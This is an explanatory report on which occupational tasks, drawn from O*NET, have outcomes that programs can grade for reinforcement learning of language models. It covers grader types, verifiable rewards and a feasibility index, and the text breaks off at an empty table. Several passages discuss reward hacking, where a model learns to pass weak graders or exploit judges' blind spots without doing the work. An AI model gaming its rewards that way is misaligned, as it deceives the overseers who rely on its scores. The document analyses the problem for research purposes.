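# Which occupational tasks have outcomes that can be checked automatically for reinforcement learning

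## Rewards, graders and lists of occupational tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use it to teach skills that range from school mathematics to spreadsheet work. Whatever scores the attempts is called a grader. An ordinary computer program can grade some kinds of work, for example by comparing a payroll total with the correct figure. Nobody knows how to write such a program for other kinds, such as advising a manager on where to cut costs, so developers rely on human opinion or on a second language model to judge the result. The share of paid work that a program can grade affects what AI systems can learn, how their training can go wrong, and how much developers have to build to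 train them.

### The training loop

One round of training has four steps. First, the model receives an assignment, such as a mathematics problem. It then produces several attempts, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. A grader scores each attempt. Finally, the training software changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems automatically, describes the simplest form of this loop, in which a correct solution scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

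Developers never show the model a worked solution during reinforcement learning, whereas in supervised fine-tuning they collect good examples and train the model to imitate them. One good example is enough for imitation. Barber and Denain point out in an article for the research organisation Epoch AI that reinforcement learning needs several attempts with enough variation in their scores. Their article draws on the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and the firms that supply them.

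A common algorithm for the last step, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes it clear why the variation matters. As *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, GRPO judges each attempt against the mean and the spread of the rewards in its own group. If the model makes $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the "advantage" of attempt $i$ is

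$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

and the size and sign of $A_i$ determine how strongly, and in which direction, the update pushes. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Now suppose all eight fail. Every reward equals the mean, the numerator is zero for every attempt, and the model learns nothing about the task. (The denominator is zero too, so programmers usually add a small constant to it.) Eight passes out of eight are just as uninformative.

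This limits which assignments are worth using. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a true pass rate of 2 per cent, a batch of 64 attempts still has about a 27 per cent chance of containing no successes. One interviewee suggested discarding an assignment once the model passes it around 70 per cent of the time.

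A grader that gives every attempt the same score wastes computation, just as an impossible task does. Scoring attempts on the wrong criteria does more harm, because the update then strengthens whatever earned the high scores. If a model can raise its measured reward without doing what the task was meant to achieve, training will tend to make it do so more often. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important sign of quality in training material.

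### Environments, training tasks and graders

Barber and Denain describe a training set-up in which a model works in a clone of Excel and has to turn a raw dataset into a pivot table of revenue by region. A pivot table condenses a long list of records into totals by category. The clone is the environment, meaning the software, files and tools the model works with. The dataset, the instruction and the grader, which scores the result, together make up one training task. The grader here compares the model's output with a reference solution prepared beforehand.

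One environment can hold many training tasks. A single Excel clone might support hundreds, since a developer can change the dataset and instructions without rebuilding the clone. In programming, each task more often has its own environment, because setting up a code repository in a particular state takes little work. Most mathematics problems need no environment. Barber and Denain warn that the industry uses the term loosely, and that some people call a single task and its software an "environment".

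Graders differ more than environments do. A *program check* runs code on the output or on the final state of the software. For example, if the task is to fix a bug, the grader runs the program's tests to see whether they pass. A *reference answer* is a correct result that someone produced earlier, like the prepared pivot table, and the grader compares the attempt with it. Where neither is available, developers can use a *model judge*, a language model that reads and scores the output, often with the help of a *rubric*, a list of weighted written criteria that a good output should meet. An outcome counts as checkable if a program check or a comparison with a reference answer can grade it reliably, quickly and without human judgement.

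The definition requires a reliable check, which can be hard to achieve even for a pivot table. A grader that compares the two spreadsheets cell by cell would fail a correct table that has the regions in columns where the reference has them in rows (a *false fail*). It would also pass a model that typed the right totals into the right cells by hand without making a pivot table (a *false pass*). Whether the false pass matters depends on whether the employer wanted only the totals or a table that updates itself when new sales come in. Someone has to decide this when writing the grader.

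Barber and Denain list creating slides from a brief, another office task, among the growth areas in the now sizeable market for training material. A program can check that the file opens and contains ten slides, but not whether the slides make the case the brief asked for, and most of their value depends on that.

### Verifiable rewards, and why mathematics and code came first

Before 2024, the best-known way of applying reinforcement learning to language models was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, and developers train a "reward model" to predict those choices, then train the language model using the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human preferences with a deterministic check by a program, so developers don't need to collect preference data or train a reward model, according to the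 survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025).

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which set out an openly documented recipe for training language models. Its grader returns a fixed reward (10, in practice) if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the training objective subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. *Tulu 3* acknowledges earlier work that used answer matching to improve mathematical skill alone, and it extends the method to a wider mix of assignments within a general training recipe.

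The training set in *Tulu 3* had 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematics problems from two existing collections, GSM8K and MATH, each with a known answer that the grader could compare with the model's. The other half were instructions with constraints, and the team had a function for each type of constraint that tested whether a response obeyed it. *Tulu 3* explains that the team chose these areas because verification was relatively straightforward, and left more complex verifiers for later.

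The gains were modest. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5, probably because it had little room to improve on that test. The team also found that adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward introduced noise and gave worse results than the verifiable reward alone.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used the same kind of grading to train a model that reasons at length before it answers. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could find and check it. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that laid out their reasoning in the required form. The developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks in mathematics, code and logic because they had observed that such models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale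 training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a later stage of the same project added model-based rewards for helpfulness and safety, which no rule could grade.

Mathematics and code were an obvious place to begin. A mathematics problem with a known answer is close to being a finished training task. Code can be run, and software projects often come with tests that their programmers wrote for their own purposes. Barber and Denain trace the wave to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers, and one of their interviewees credited code, and to some degree mathematics, with having started the whole exploration of environments. (The AI researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy have generalised the point into claims about which tasks AI will master first.)

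Even code can be only partly checked automatically. Another interviewee observed that many different solutions may pass the same unit tests, though some are better engineered than others. Training a model on those tests therefore doesn't reward it for the better design.

### O*NET and its task statements

Most people are paid to do something other than solve mathematics problems or write code. Estimating how much of this other work has checkable outcomes requires a list of the tasks it involves. The usual choice is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database with detailed data on 923 occupations in the United States. The US Department of Labor sponsors it through a grant to the North Carolina Department of Commerce.

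For each occupation, the database lists task statements, each a single line describing something workers in that occupation do. O*NET's list for *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks* includes "Compute wages and deductions, and enter data into computers," and its list for *Budget Analysts* includes "Seek new ways to improve efficiency and increase profits." Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so similar work in two occupations appears as two statements.

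Release 30.0 of the database matters most here because *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used it to estimate how feasible reinforcement learning is for every occupation it rates. O*NET's *Task Statements* for that release has 18,797 statements, of which 17,951 have ratings, covering 894 occupations. Release 31.0, which O*NET's *What's New?* dates to August 2026, has 18,838 statements and ratings for 911 occupations. Percentages from one release should roughly hold for the next, but the totals will differ slightly.

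People who hold the jobs, or experts on them, report whether a task is relevant to the occupation, how often it comes up, and how important it is on a scale from 1 ("Not Important") to 5 ("Extremely Important"). O*NET subtracts 1 from the importance rating, divides by 4 and multiplies by 100 to get the 0–100 score on its public website (*Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*). A task counts as "core" if at least 67 per cent of respondents find it relevant and its mean importance is 3 or more. Some of the panels are small. For one research occupation, the sample lines in the statements file are based on 25 or 26 experts each.

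Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink average task scores into a score for each occupation, weighting each task by its importance rating. These weights differ fairly little between tasks. In an earlier edition of the budget analysts' profile, O*NET scored giving advice and technical assistance on budgets at 84 out of 100 and seeking new efficiencies at 59. On the original 1-to-5 scale these are about 4.4 and 3.4, so the first task counts for only about 1.3 times as much as the second. Because the scale starts at 1, a task that every respondent called unimportant would still get a fifth of the maximum weight.

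Importance is also different from hours, wages or headcount. The payroll clerks' profile has 21 task statements for about 161,000 workers, and the budget analysts' has 15 for about 50,000, but a plain count gives every statement the same weight. Forty per cent of task statements is therefore not the same as forty per cent of working time, and O*NET's ratings alone are not enough to convert one into the other, because they measure how often a task is done but not how long it takes.

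A more basic difficulty is that a task statement names a general activity, but a grader can only check the result of a specific assignment. "Compute wages and deductions" has no right answer until somebody supplies time sheets, pay rates, the tax rules for a particular place and year, and a payroll program in which to enter the figures. Each employee then has a definite correct net pay, which a program can compare with the model's figure. The same statement could give rise to thousands of such training tasks, some trivial and some full of awkward cases like retroactive raises.

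Seeking new ways to improve efficiency is hard to treat this way. A developer can easily write an assignment that provides a company's accounts and asks for proposals, but there is no single correct proposal to prepare in advance. A proposal's effect on profits may appear only months later, when it is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened to the company. The developer could narrow the assignment until it has a definite answer, such as a list of duplicate invoices, but this might train a different skill from the one the task statement describes.

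Many task statements combine work that a program can check with work that needs judgment. One statement for survey researchers covers preparing and presenting summaries of survey data, with tables, graphs and fact sheets. A program can verify the percentages in a table, but a reader, or a model judge in place of one, has to decide whether the fact sheet explains the survey clearly. Two careful people sorting the inventory into checkable and uncheckable tasks could therefore classify this statement differently.

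What share of occupational tasks can be checked automatically, and how much does that figure depend on who sorts the tasks and by what rule? What forms does reward hacking take when a program grades the work, and when a model with a rubric does? How many environments would developers need to cover both kinds of work? One spreadsheet clone can serve hundreds of training tasks, but each task still needs a working grader.

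## What makes an outcome automatically checkable

A grader works if its verdict on each attempt matches the one a competent person with enough time would reach. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, sets out the ideal case formally. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible problems, $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of possible solutions, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of pairs $(x, y)$ in which $y$ is a valid solution to $x$. A problem domain is verifiable if developers have a deterministic procedure

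$$\text{Verify}: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y} \to \{0, 1\}$$

that always finishes, and that returns 1 if and only if $(x, y)$ is in $\mathcal{R}$. A problem may have one valid solution, several or none.

In a payroll task, $x$ is the time sheets, pay rates and tax rules, and $y$ is the state of the payroll software when the model stops. Someone has to decide what belongs in $\mathcal{R}$ before the procedure can be written, including whether a run with the right net pay still counts if the model also changed an employee's address.

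Few office tasks will ever have a grader that passes work if and only if it is right, so a usable definition has to allow some error. An outcome is checkable if a program can grade it within seconds, with no person or model judging the attempt, and with few enough false passes and false fails that training still improves the work itself. The acceptable error rate depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose 2 per cent of attempts at a hard task are right, and the grader passes all of those along with 2 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it passes 200 right ones and 196 wrong ones. Almost half the rewards go to wrong attempts, even though the grader is 98 per cent accurate. If the model were right half the time, the same grader would give only about 2 per cent of its rewards to wrong attempts.

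The error rate may also rise during training, because the model learns to produce whatever passes, including mistakes the verifier misses. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends measuring how much a verifier's error grows from the start to the end of training, and deliberately searching for bad attempts that it accepts. According to the survey, robotics researchers have not yet run such a search against a learned verifier.

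Developers can catch some broken graders with little effort. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical software, requires each task's grader to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference end state. A payroll grader that only checked whether the "net pay" column was filled in would meet both requirements, so *UI-Mate* adds a second stage that tests whether the grader reflects the task's instruction. A grader also has to return a verdict. *Veritas* (2026) uses Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and other benchmarks to compare systems that write graders automatically. On Terminal-Bench, the system whose graders judged best ranked near the bottom because a third of the attempts got no verdict.

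Better programming can't remove every error. If two qualified teachers disagree about whether a lesson plan is good, a deterministic program will contradict one of them whichever score it gives. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate where such disagreement remains. A developer could treat one teacher's verdicts as correct, but the model would then learn that teacher's preferences.

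### Wei's five conditions and Karpathy's three

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties that make a task easier to train AI on:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- **Fast to verify:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalable to verify:** a developer can check many solutions at once.
- **Low noise:** the score follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
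- **Continuous reward:** the score ranks solutions by how good they are, instead of only separating right from wrong.

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. A program can check that the eleven fit without overlapping and rank solutions by the size of the outer hexagon.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. He uses the word "proportional" loosely for this relationship, since he gives no scale for either quantity.

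Andrej Karpathy's test in *Verifiability* is whether an AI can practise the task. For that, the environment has to be *resettable*, so the model can start again; *efficient*, so it can make many attempts; and *rewardable*, meaning an automated process can reward any attempt.

Karpathy's "efficient" overlaps with Wei's "fast" and "scalable", but Wei is describing the check and Karpathy the whole attempt. A negotiation with a real supplier, for example, might take three weeks and end in a definite price. A program can read the price instantly, so the task does well on Wei's list, but a model could practise it only about seventeen times a year. The supplier also remembers the last round and can't be reset, and Wei's list has no condition about resetting.

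Karpathy, however, doesn't require the reward to be a good measure of anything else. His examples of verifiable tasks include the time people spend watching videos, which a platform can measure exactly. If the platform wanted satisfied viewers, viewing time might be a poor measure of success and would then do poorly on Wei's low-noise condition.

Continuous reward helps but isn't required. *Tulu 3* and *DeepSeek-R1* both trained on answers that were simply right or wrong, and Wei concedes that most benchmarks don't offer graded scores. Partial credit is most useful when every attempt in a group would otherwise score zero. For instance, a payroll grader could score each attempt by the share of employees paid correctly, which would distinguish nearly correct attempts from very poor ones.

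### Four properties that resemble checkability

**The task can be fully specified.** Karpathy contrasts hand-written software, which automates what a programmer can specify, with trained networks, which automate what people can verify. Economist David Autor's *LAIbor Economics* (2026) similarly describes traditional computing as following rules to carry out codifiable, "routine" tasks. Checking requires a description of the finished result, but not of the steps that lead to it. When the steps can also be described, a model may be unnecessary. Ordinary payroll software, for example, already computes net pay from clean inputs. A model is useful for work that nobody has reduced to steps, such as working out from a manager's rambling email who gets a retroactive raise and from what date, and the result of that work can still be definite.

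An employer who uses the AI model also has to explain what they want. In the model of human effort in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), this work remains even when checking is perfect, because a test can show whether an output is correct without showing what the correct output is.

**The task can be simulated.** A second language model can play the client in a therapy session thousands of times at little cost, but this doesn't show whether any of the sessions went well. Chemists can measure how much a catalyst speeds up a reaction even when they can't simulate the reaction. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei expects AI to eventually optimise searches like the one for better catalysts, if people build systems that measure the results quickly and at scale. Because a task can be easy to simulate but hard to verify, or the reverse, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink score the two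 separately. Karpathy's list combines them, since resetting and making many attempts both depend largely on a good simulation, and this accounts for most of the difference between his list and Wei's.

**Work that leaves a file is not always easy to check.** A legal brief and a spreadsheet are both tangible outputs, but the brief is harder to grade. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's ratings, tangibility of the output is one of the two highest-scoring dimensions of eight, and verification is one of the two lowest. Some work can be checked even though it leaves no document. For example, a program can check that a meeting room was booked just by looking at the calendar.

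**A person can quickly check the result by using it.** Wei notes that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working. This helps whoever commissioned the website, but it is too slow for a developer who needs scores for a training run. At one minute per check, checking 64 attempts at each of 1,000 training tasks would take a person more than 1,000 hours.

Work can also be easy to grade in training but hard to check afterwards, a mismatch that is easier to overlook than the reverse. A developer who invents a company for a payroll task can work out the right figures beforehand, but the owner of a real company has no answer key. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim calls such keys "privileged information", which makes a check possible in training but is often missing when someone uses the model.

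Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this second cost. For task $i$, the cost for a human to verify the outcome is

$$c_H(i) = w(S_{nm}) \cdot \frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

where $t_{fb}(i)$ is the time until the truth about the outcome comes out, $S_{nm}$ is the verifier's accumulated experience, and $w(S_{nm})$ is the wage that this experience commands. The delay might be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay, and not just the minutes spent checking, because the expert is answerable for the decision until any error comes to light. Experience lets an expert anticipate the outcome sooner, but it also makes the expert's time more expensive.

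A firm can afford to verify a task if the cost of verification, $c_H(i)$, is below its budget for it. Catalini and colleagues put work that is cheap to automate and affordable to verify in a "Safe Industrial Zone", and work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify in a "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have an incentive to deploy AI without oversight. $c_H(i)$ covers only the verification that remains after automatic checks, because they count checks such as unit tests as part of doing the work. Checking a task in training can be much faster than verifying it in use. A developer can grade practice sales forecasts instantly against last year's sales, but a firm that relies on a forecast for next year has to wait a year to check it.

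### From software checks to delayed outcomes

The source of the judgement, according to *No Free Checker*, determines how much a verifier costs, how often developers can query it and how much its score can prove. Graders for office work can be put in order on the same basis:

1. **Check of software state.** A program looks at what the model left behind, such as the entries in a database.
2. **Test suite.** A program runs the model's product, usually code, on inputs chosen beforehand.
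3. **Reference answer.** The prepared pivot table is an example.
4. **Rubric with a model judge.** Developers could grade slides this way.
5. **Holistic judgement.** A person or a model scores the output as a whole, without a list of criteria.
6. **Real outcome.** The score depends on what happens months later, for example whether a customer renews a contract.

For the first three, people exercise judgement once, when they write the check or the answer, and a program then applies it to every attempt at almost no cost. With a rubric, people choose the criteria once, but a model has to interpret them for each attempt. With holistic judgement, the scorer also chooses the criteria. Only the first three can make an outcome checkable as defined here.

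This order ranks graders by speed and repeatability, but a slower, less repeatable grader can give a more valuable score. Employers often care about whether the customer renewed, and the quicker graders stand in for that outcome. The top three also differ in which answers they accept. *RLVE* (2025), which trains models on program-generated puzzles, grades a Sudoku by testing whether the grid obeys the rules. Comparing the grid with a stored solution would reject other valid grids when a puzzle has more than one solution.

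A high place in the order doesn't guarantee a good grader either, and a sloppy test suite may well be worse than a careful rubric. *Veritas* found that the official graders on Terminal-Bench erred more often by accepting wrong solutions, while automatically generated graders erred mainly by rejecting correct ones.

### Seven kinds of work

A program can confirm something about each of these kinds of work, but how much that is worth varies widely.

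| Work | What a program could confirm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll run | Net pay and tax for each employee; no stray changes to other records | False time sheets; an odd entry that the clerk should have queried |
| Tax return | Arithmetic; consistency between forms; agreement with a prepared return | Whether a doubtful deduction is defensible; income the client forgot to mention |
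| Translation | Numbers, names and required terms; overlap with a reference translation | Changes in meaning; the wrong tone |
| Sales forecast | The gap between forecast and actual sales | Whether a close forecast was skilful or lucky |
| Legal brief | That the cited cases exist, the quotations match and the length is within the court's limit | Whether the cases support the argument; whether it would persuade a judge |
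| Lesson plan | Required topics; timings that add up; a complete list of materials | Whether this class would learn anything from it |
| Therapy session | Its length; whether the therapist asked the required safety questions | Whether the client felt understood, and later got better because of it |

Payroll clerks and tax preparers are both among the ten highest-scoring occupations in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, but a tax return is harder to grade than a payroll. Two competent preparers can file different returns for the same self-employed client because they disagree about how much of her rent is a business expense. Grading against a single reference answer would mark one of them wrong. Developers can avoid this by inventing clients with clear-cut finances, but then the training leaves out some of the work that people hire a good preparer to do.

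Scoring a translation by the words it shares with a reference answer can reward a wrong translation and penalize a correct one. If the reference for a warranty reads "This guarantee does not cover water damage," a translation that drops the "not" shares nearly every word with it but tells customers that water damage is covered. A correct translation that says damage from water is excluded shares far fewer words and would score lower. Judging the meaning takes a reader, so most translation work falls at the level of a rubric or holistic judgement.

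A sales forecast can be checked automatically even though its real outcome arrives months later. The developer can give the model a company's records up to some past date and grade its forecast against the sales that followed. This works because those sales would have been the same whatever the model predicted. The model must not have seen the later figures during its earlier training, or the exercise tests memory. A sales strategy, which might be part of the same manager's job, can't be checked this way because it would have changed the sales, and the old records don't show what would have happened under a different strategy.

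For legal work, *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a language model draft the reasoning and a formal verifier accept or reject it, an arrangement borrowed from AI work in mathematics. If lawyers could translate the rules and facts into a formal language, a program could confirm that the conclusion follows from them. This might work for a question about filing deadlines, but much of the argument in a negligence case is about whether the defendant behaved reasonably, and someone has to decide that before the verifier can check the rest. Winning the case would also be a poor reward, because the verdict comes late and depends on the facts and the opposing lawyer as well as the brief.

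The lesson plan and the therapy session are hardest to grade because the result depends on other people. A plan that works with one class may fail with another, and a client may improve because she has found a new job. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use psychotherapy outcomes as their example of contested professional judgement, at the opposite end of their scale from code that compiles. A program can confirm everything listed for these two tasks, but those checks show almost nothing about whether the work was good.

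### The argument that AI will automate checkable work first

Wei's and Karpathy's claims are about training. To reach a conclusion about jobs, the argument needs four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning can make a model very good at any learnable task for which developers can score many attempts cheaply and accurately.
2. For other tasks, developers have to rely on weaker methods.
3. Developers will build training tasks for the work they can score.
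4. Employers will hand work over to a model that does it well and cheaply.

If all four hold, AI should take over checkable work before otherwise similar work that isn't checkable.

Wei supports the first premise by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it appears because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. As Wei notes, such benchmarks would struggle to become popular. The law is also difficult to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". If a model fails at a checkable task, the task may be impossible, or AI may solve it later. Wei also makes a more testable prediction, that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years. Progress in mathematics and code fits the premise better than the benchmark record does, because developers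 deliberately used verifiable rewards there.

Karpathy supports the second premise by arguing that models can improve at an unverifiable task only through imitation or the "magic" of generalisation. How much skill carries over from checkable work is an empirical question, and if a lot does, that would undermine the premise.

Karpathy has since qualified the third. In an interview transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he attributes current models' uneven abilities to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He recalls that chess improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because someone at OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data. He also describes asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Leading models told him to walk, although he would need the car there. Nearly everyone agrees on the answer, and a program could grade it by looking for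 a single word, so checkability alone isn't enough to make models good at a task.

The fourth premise has the most exceptions. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner treats ease of verification as one of several reasons for AI's uneven progress. She describes a colleague whose job managing grants at Georgetown University involves awkward software portals, out-of-date guidance and knowing whom to ask for an exception. Much of this context is hard to give to a model, even if the final figures are definite. Toner's other reasons include tasks with a physical component and adversaries who try to trick the system. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that models will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits the speed of progress.

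Adoption so far also gives some support to a rival explanation, that AI spreads first where people can check its output quickly. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely used systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can verify in seconds. Image generators spread even though no program can reliably check whether an illustration suits a magazine article, which an editor can see at a glance. For deployment, a quick human check may matter more than an automatic one, so it is safer to claim that training works best on automatically checkable work than that such work is automated first.

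### Is checking easier than doing?

Checking work is not always easier than doing it, although much of the argument's appeal comes from the idea that it is. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that a diet of bison and broccoli is easy to propose but would take years to test. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) similarly contrasts Sudoku, which takes exponential time to solve but not to check, with multiplying two matrices, where checking has no such advantage.

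Checking an outcome can be harder than producing it. As an extreme example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. The intuition that checking is easier comes largely from a class of problems called NP, which is defined as having solutions that are easy to check. The intuition probably holds for those problems, but it tells us little about others.

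One reply is that a grader can reject any program it can't show will stop, and the model can try again with a simpler one. This is reasonable, but it fails some correct programs and steers the model towards work that is easy to check.

A second reply is that developers can do the hard part beforehand. Wei's example is an answer key, which reduces checking a competition problem to a trivial comparison. Kim notes that without the key, checking the final answer is almost as hard as solving the problem, so someone still has to do that work in advance. Sometimes the developer can reduce the work by starting from the answer. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, and the product gives a hard factoring problem with a known solution. Similarly, for office work, a developer can plant twelve errors in a clean set of accounts and ask the model to find them.

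There is also some direct evidence that checking is easier for models than solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly, as measured against human annotators, than they had written correctly. This shows only that they did better than they would have by approving every step, which would have made the two shares equal.

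*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, argues that people are bad at finding the bugs in a large code base, but can tell much more easily whether a possible bug is real once a second model points it out. This helps with each bug the model mentions but doesn't show that there are no others, and a grader that passes the software is in effect treating the parts nobody flagged as correct.

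Kim adds that producing an answer is, in one sense, simpler than checking one. Anyone with a perfect checker can build a solver by adding a search through possible answers. The reverse doesn't work, because a solver needs to find only some of the correct answers, while a checker has to recognise all of them. An accountant who always lays out budgets the same way can produce good ones for years and still be unable to grade unfamiliar layouts. Similarly, a grader built around one reference solution can fail to recognise other correct solutions.

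The developer therefore needs an advantage over the model on the particular task, which matters more for reinforcement learning than whether checking is easier than doing in general. That advantage can come from a mathematical shortcut, a purchased answer or a problem built from a known answer. With the planted accounting errors, the developer has an advantage because they know where the errors are. For "Seek new ways to improve efficiency", the developer has no such advantage unless someone first changes the task.

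### Softer rewards also train models

Where no such advantage exists, developers can still reward a model in other ways. They trained chatbots on human preferences before verifiable rewards became common. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Karpathy says almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests a "council" of model judges for writing. If he is right, the second premise overstates the gap between the two kinds of work.

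Defenders of the argument can reply that soft rewards are worse. When people disagree about quality, the same output earns different scores from different raters, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* shows that the resulting noise grows with the disagreement. Averaging over many raters reduces this noise somewhat, but it doesn't remove consistent errors, which a model has time to find during a long training run. For this reason, *DeepSeek-R1* kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks. Adding more judges may not help much if they all miss the same things. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

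This matters less if model judges are accurate, and they may be accurate enough for much ordinary work. In that case, tasks should be ranked by the quality of the best available grader, with no sharp line between programs and models. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink do something close to this when they rate verification from 1 to 10 and give credit for rubrics and model judges. A high score on such a scale doesn't necessarily mean that a program can grade the task, so any estimate of the share of checkable tasks must first set a cutoff.

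## Scoring all O*NET task statements for verifiability

Estimating what share of work has checkable outcomes requires rating thousands of task statements. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used language models to rate 17,951 of them from O*NET, because a person would need about 1,500 hours at five minutes per statement. Their RL Feasibility Index estimates how feasible it would be to build a training environment for each task. One of its eight components scores how well a grader could verify the outcome.

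The paper came out in May 2026 and was later revised, with the statements rescored by newer models. The revised figures replace the first ones, but comparing the two sets gives some idea of how much the results change when a different model does the rating.

### How the index works

For each statement, the model receives the occupation's title, the statement and a long set of instructions. It first determines whether someone can do the task mainly by digital means, a pass-or-fail test that the paper calls the physical feasibility gate. A task that fails, such as laying a floor, gets an index of zero and no further scores. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use this gate because they are interested in training environments that exist in software, and they exclude robotics.

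If the task passes, the model describes it in general terms, including its main output, the tools it needs and what makes it hard to verify. The model also predicts which of the eight dimensions will score lowest. It then scores each dimension from 1 to 10, writing a two- or three-sentence justification before each score.

| Dimension | What a score of 1 means | What a score of 10 means |
|---|---|---|
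| Verification method | Only rare experts can judge the work, and they disagree | A program can check it with certainty |
| Environment simulability | The task needs live markets or real people with something at stake | The setting is already digital and costs almost nothing to copy |
| State observability | Critical information is tacit | All the information is available digitally |
| Task variability | Every instance is different | Every instance has the same structure |
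| Sequential decision depth | The task takes dozens of decisions that depend on one another | The task takes a single step |
| Feedback density | Feedback is rare, late and general | Feedback is immediate and specific to each step |
| Tool accessibility | The work happens in complex proprietary software that nobody can script | The work is pure text or code, or runs through machine interfaces |
| Output tangibility | The work leaves nothing to inspect | The work leaves a self-contained product |

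The index is the average of the eight scores, stretched to run from 0 to 100. If $S_{i,d}$ is the score of task $i$ on dimension $d$, then

$$RL_i = \frac{\bar{S}_i - 1}{9} \times 100, \qquad \bar{S}_i = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{d=1}^{8} S_{i,d}$$

The paper doesn't print all eight scores for any single statement, so the scores in this example are invented. Take the payroll clerks' statement "Compute wages and deductions, and enter data into computers." It passes the gate. Suppose it gets 9 for verification, 8 for simulability, 8 for observability, 6 for variability, 6 for decision depth, 8 for feedback, 6 for tool access and 9 for tangibility. The scores add up to 60 and average 7.5, so the index is

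$$RL_i = \frac{7.5 - 1}{9} \times 100 \approx 72.2$$

Each point on any dimension is worth about 1.4 points on the index.

The model has to rate each task as the given occupation does it. "Prepare reports" should score high for a statistical assistant, who formats tables of numbers, and low for a chief sustainability officer, who weighs qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties. O*NET's importance weights make almost no difference when Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink combine the task scores into occupation scores. In the first version, the weighted and unweighted scores had a correlation of 0.999.

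Two instructions affect what the verification score means. The scoring model should assume that training starts from a capable general-purpose model. It should also judge feasibility by methods that are available now or could plausibly be available within five years, taking into account progress in model judges and synthetic data.

The revised version takes its main scores from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and checks them against ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The first version relied mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

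### How many statements get a high verification score

Gemini 3.8 Flash returned usable scores for 17,893 statements. Of these, 43.9 per cent failed the gate, leaving 10,045 tasks that people can do mainly on a computer. Their mean score for verification was 5.2, the second lowest mean among the eight dimensions. The quartiles were 3, 5 and 7.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink don't publish a checkable fraction, but the quartiles set limits on what it could be. The upper quartile is 7, so at least a quarter of the statements that pass the gate, or about 2,500, score 7 or more. That is about 14 per cent of all the scored statements. The median is 5, so no more than half of the passing statements can score 6 or more. At the other end, at least a quarter score 3 or less. The same reasoning gives a range for any cut-off between 3 and 8:

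| Lowest verification score that counts as checkable | Share of statements that pass the gate | Share of all scored statements |
|---|---|---|
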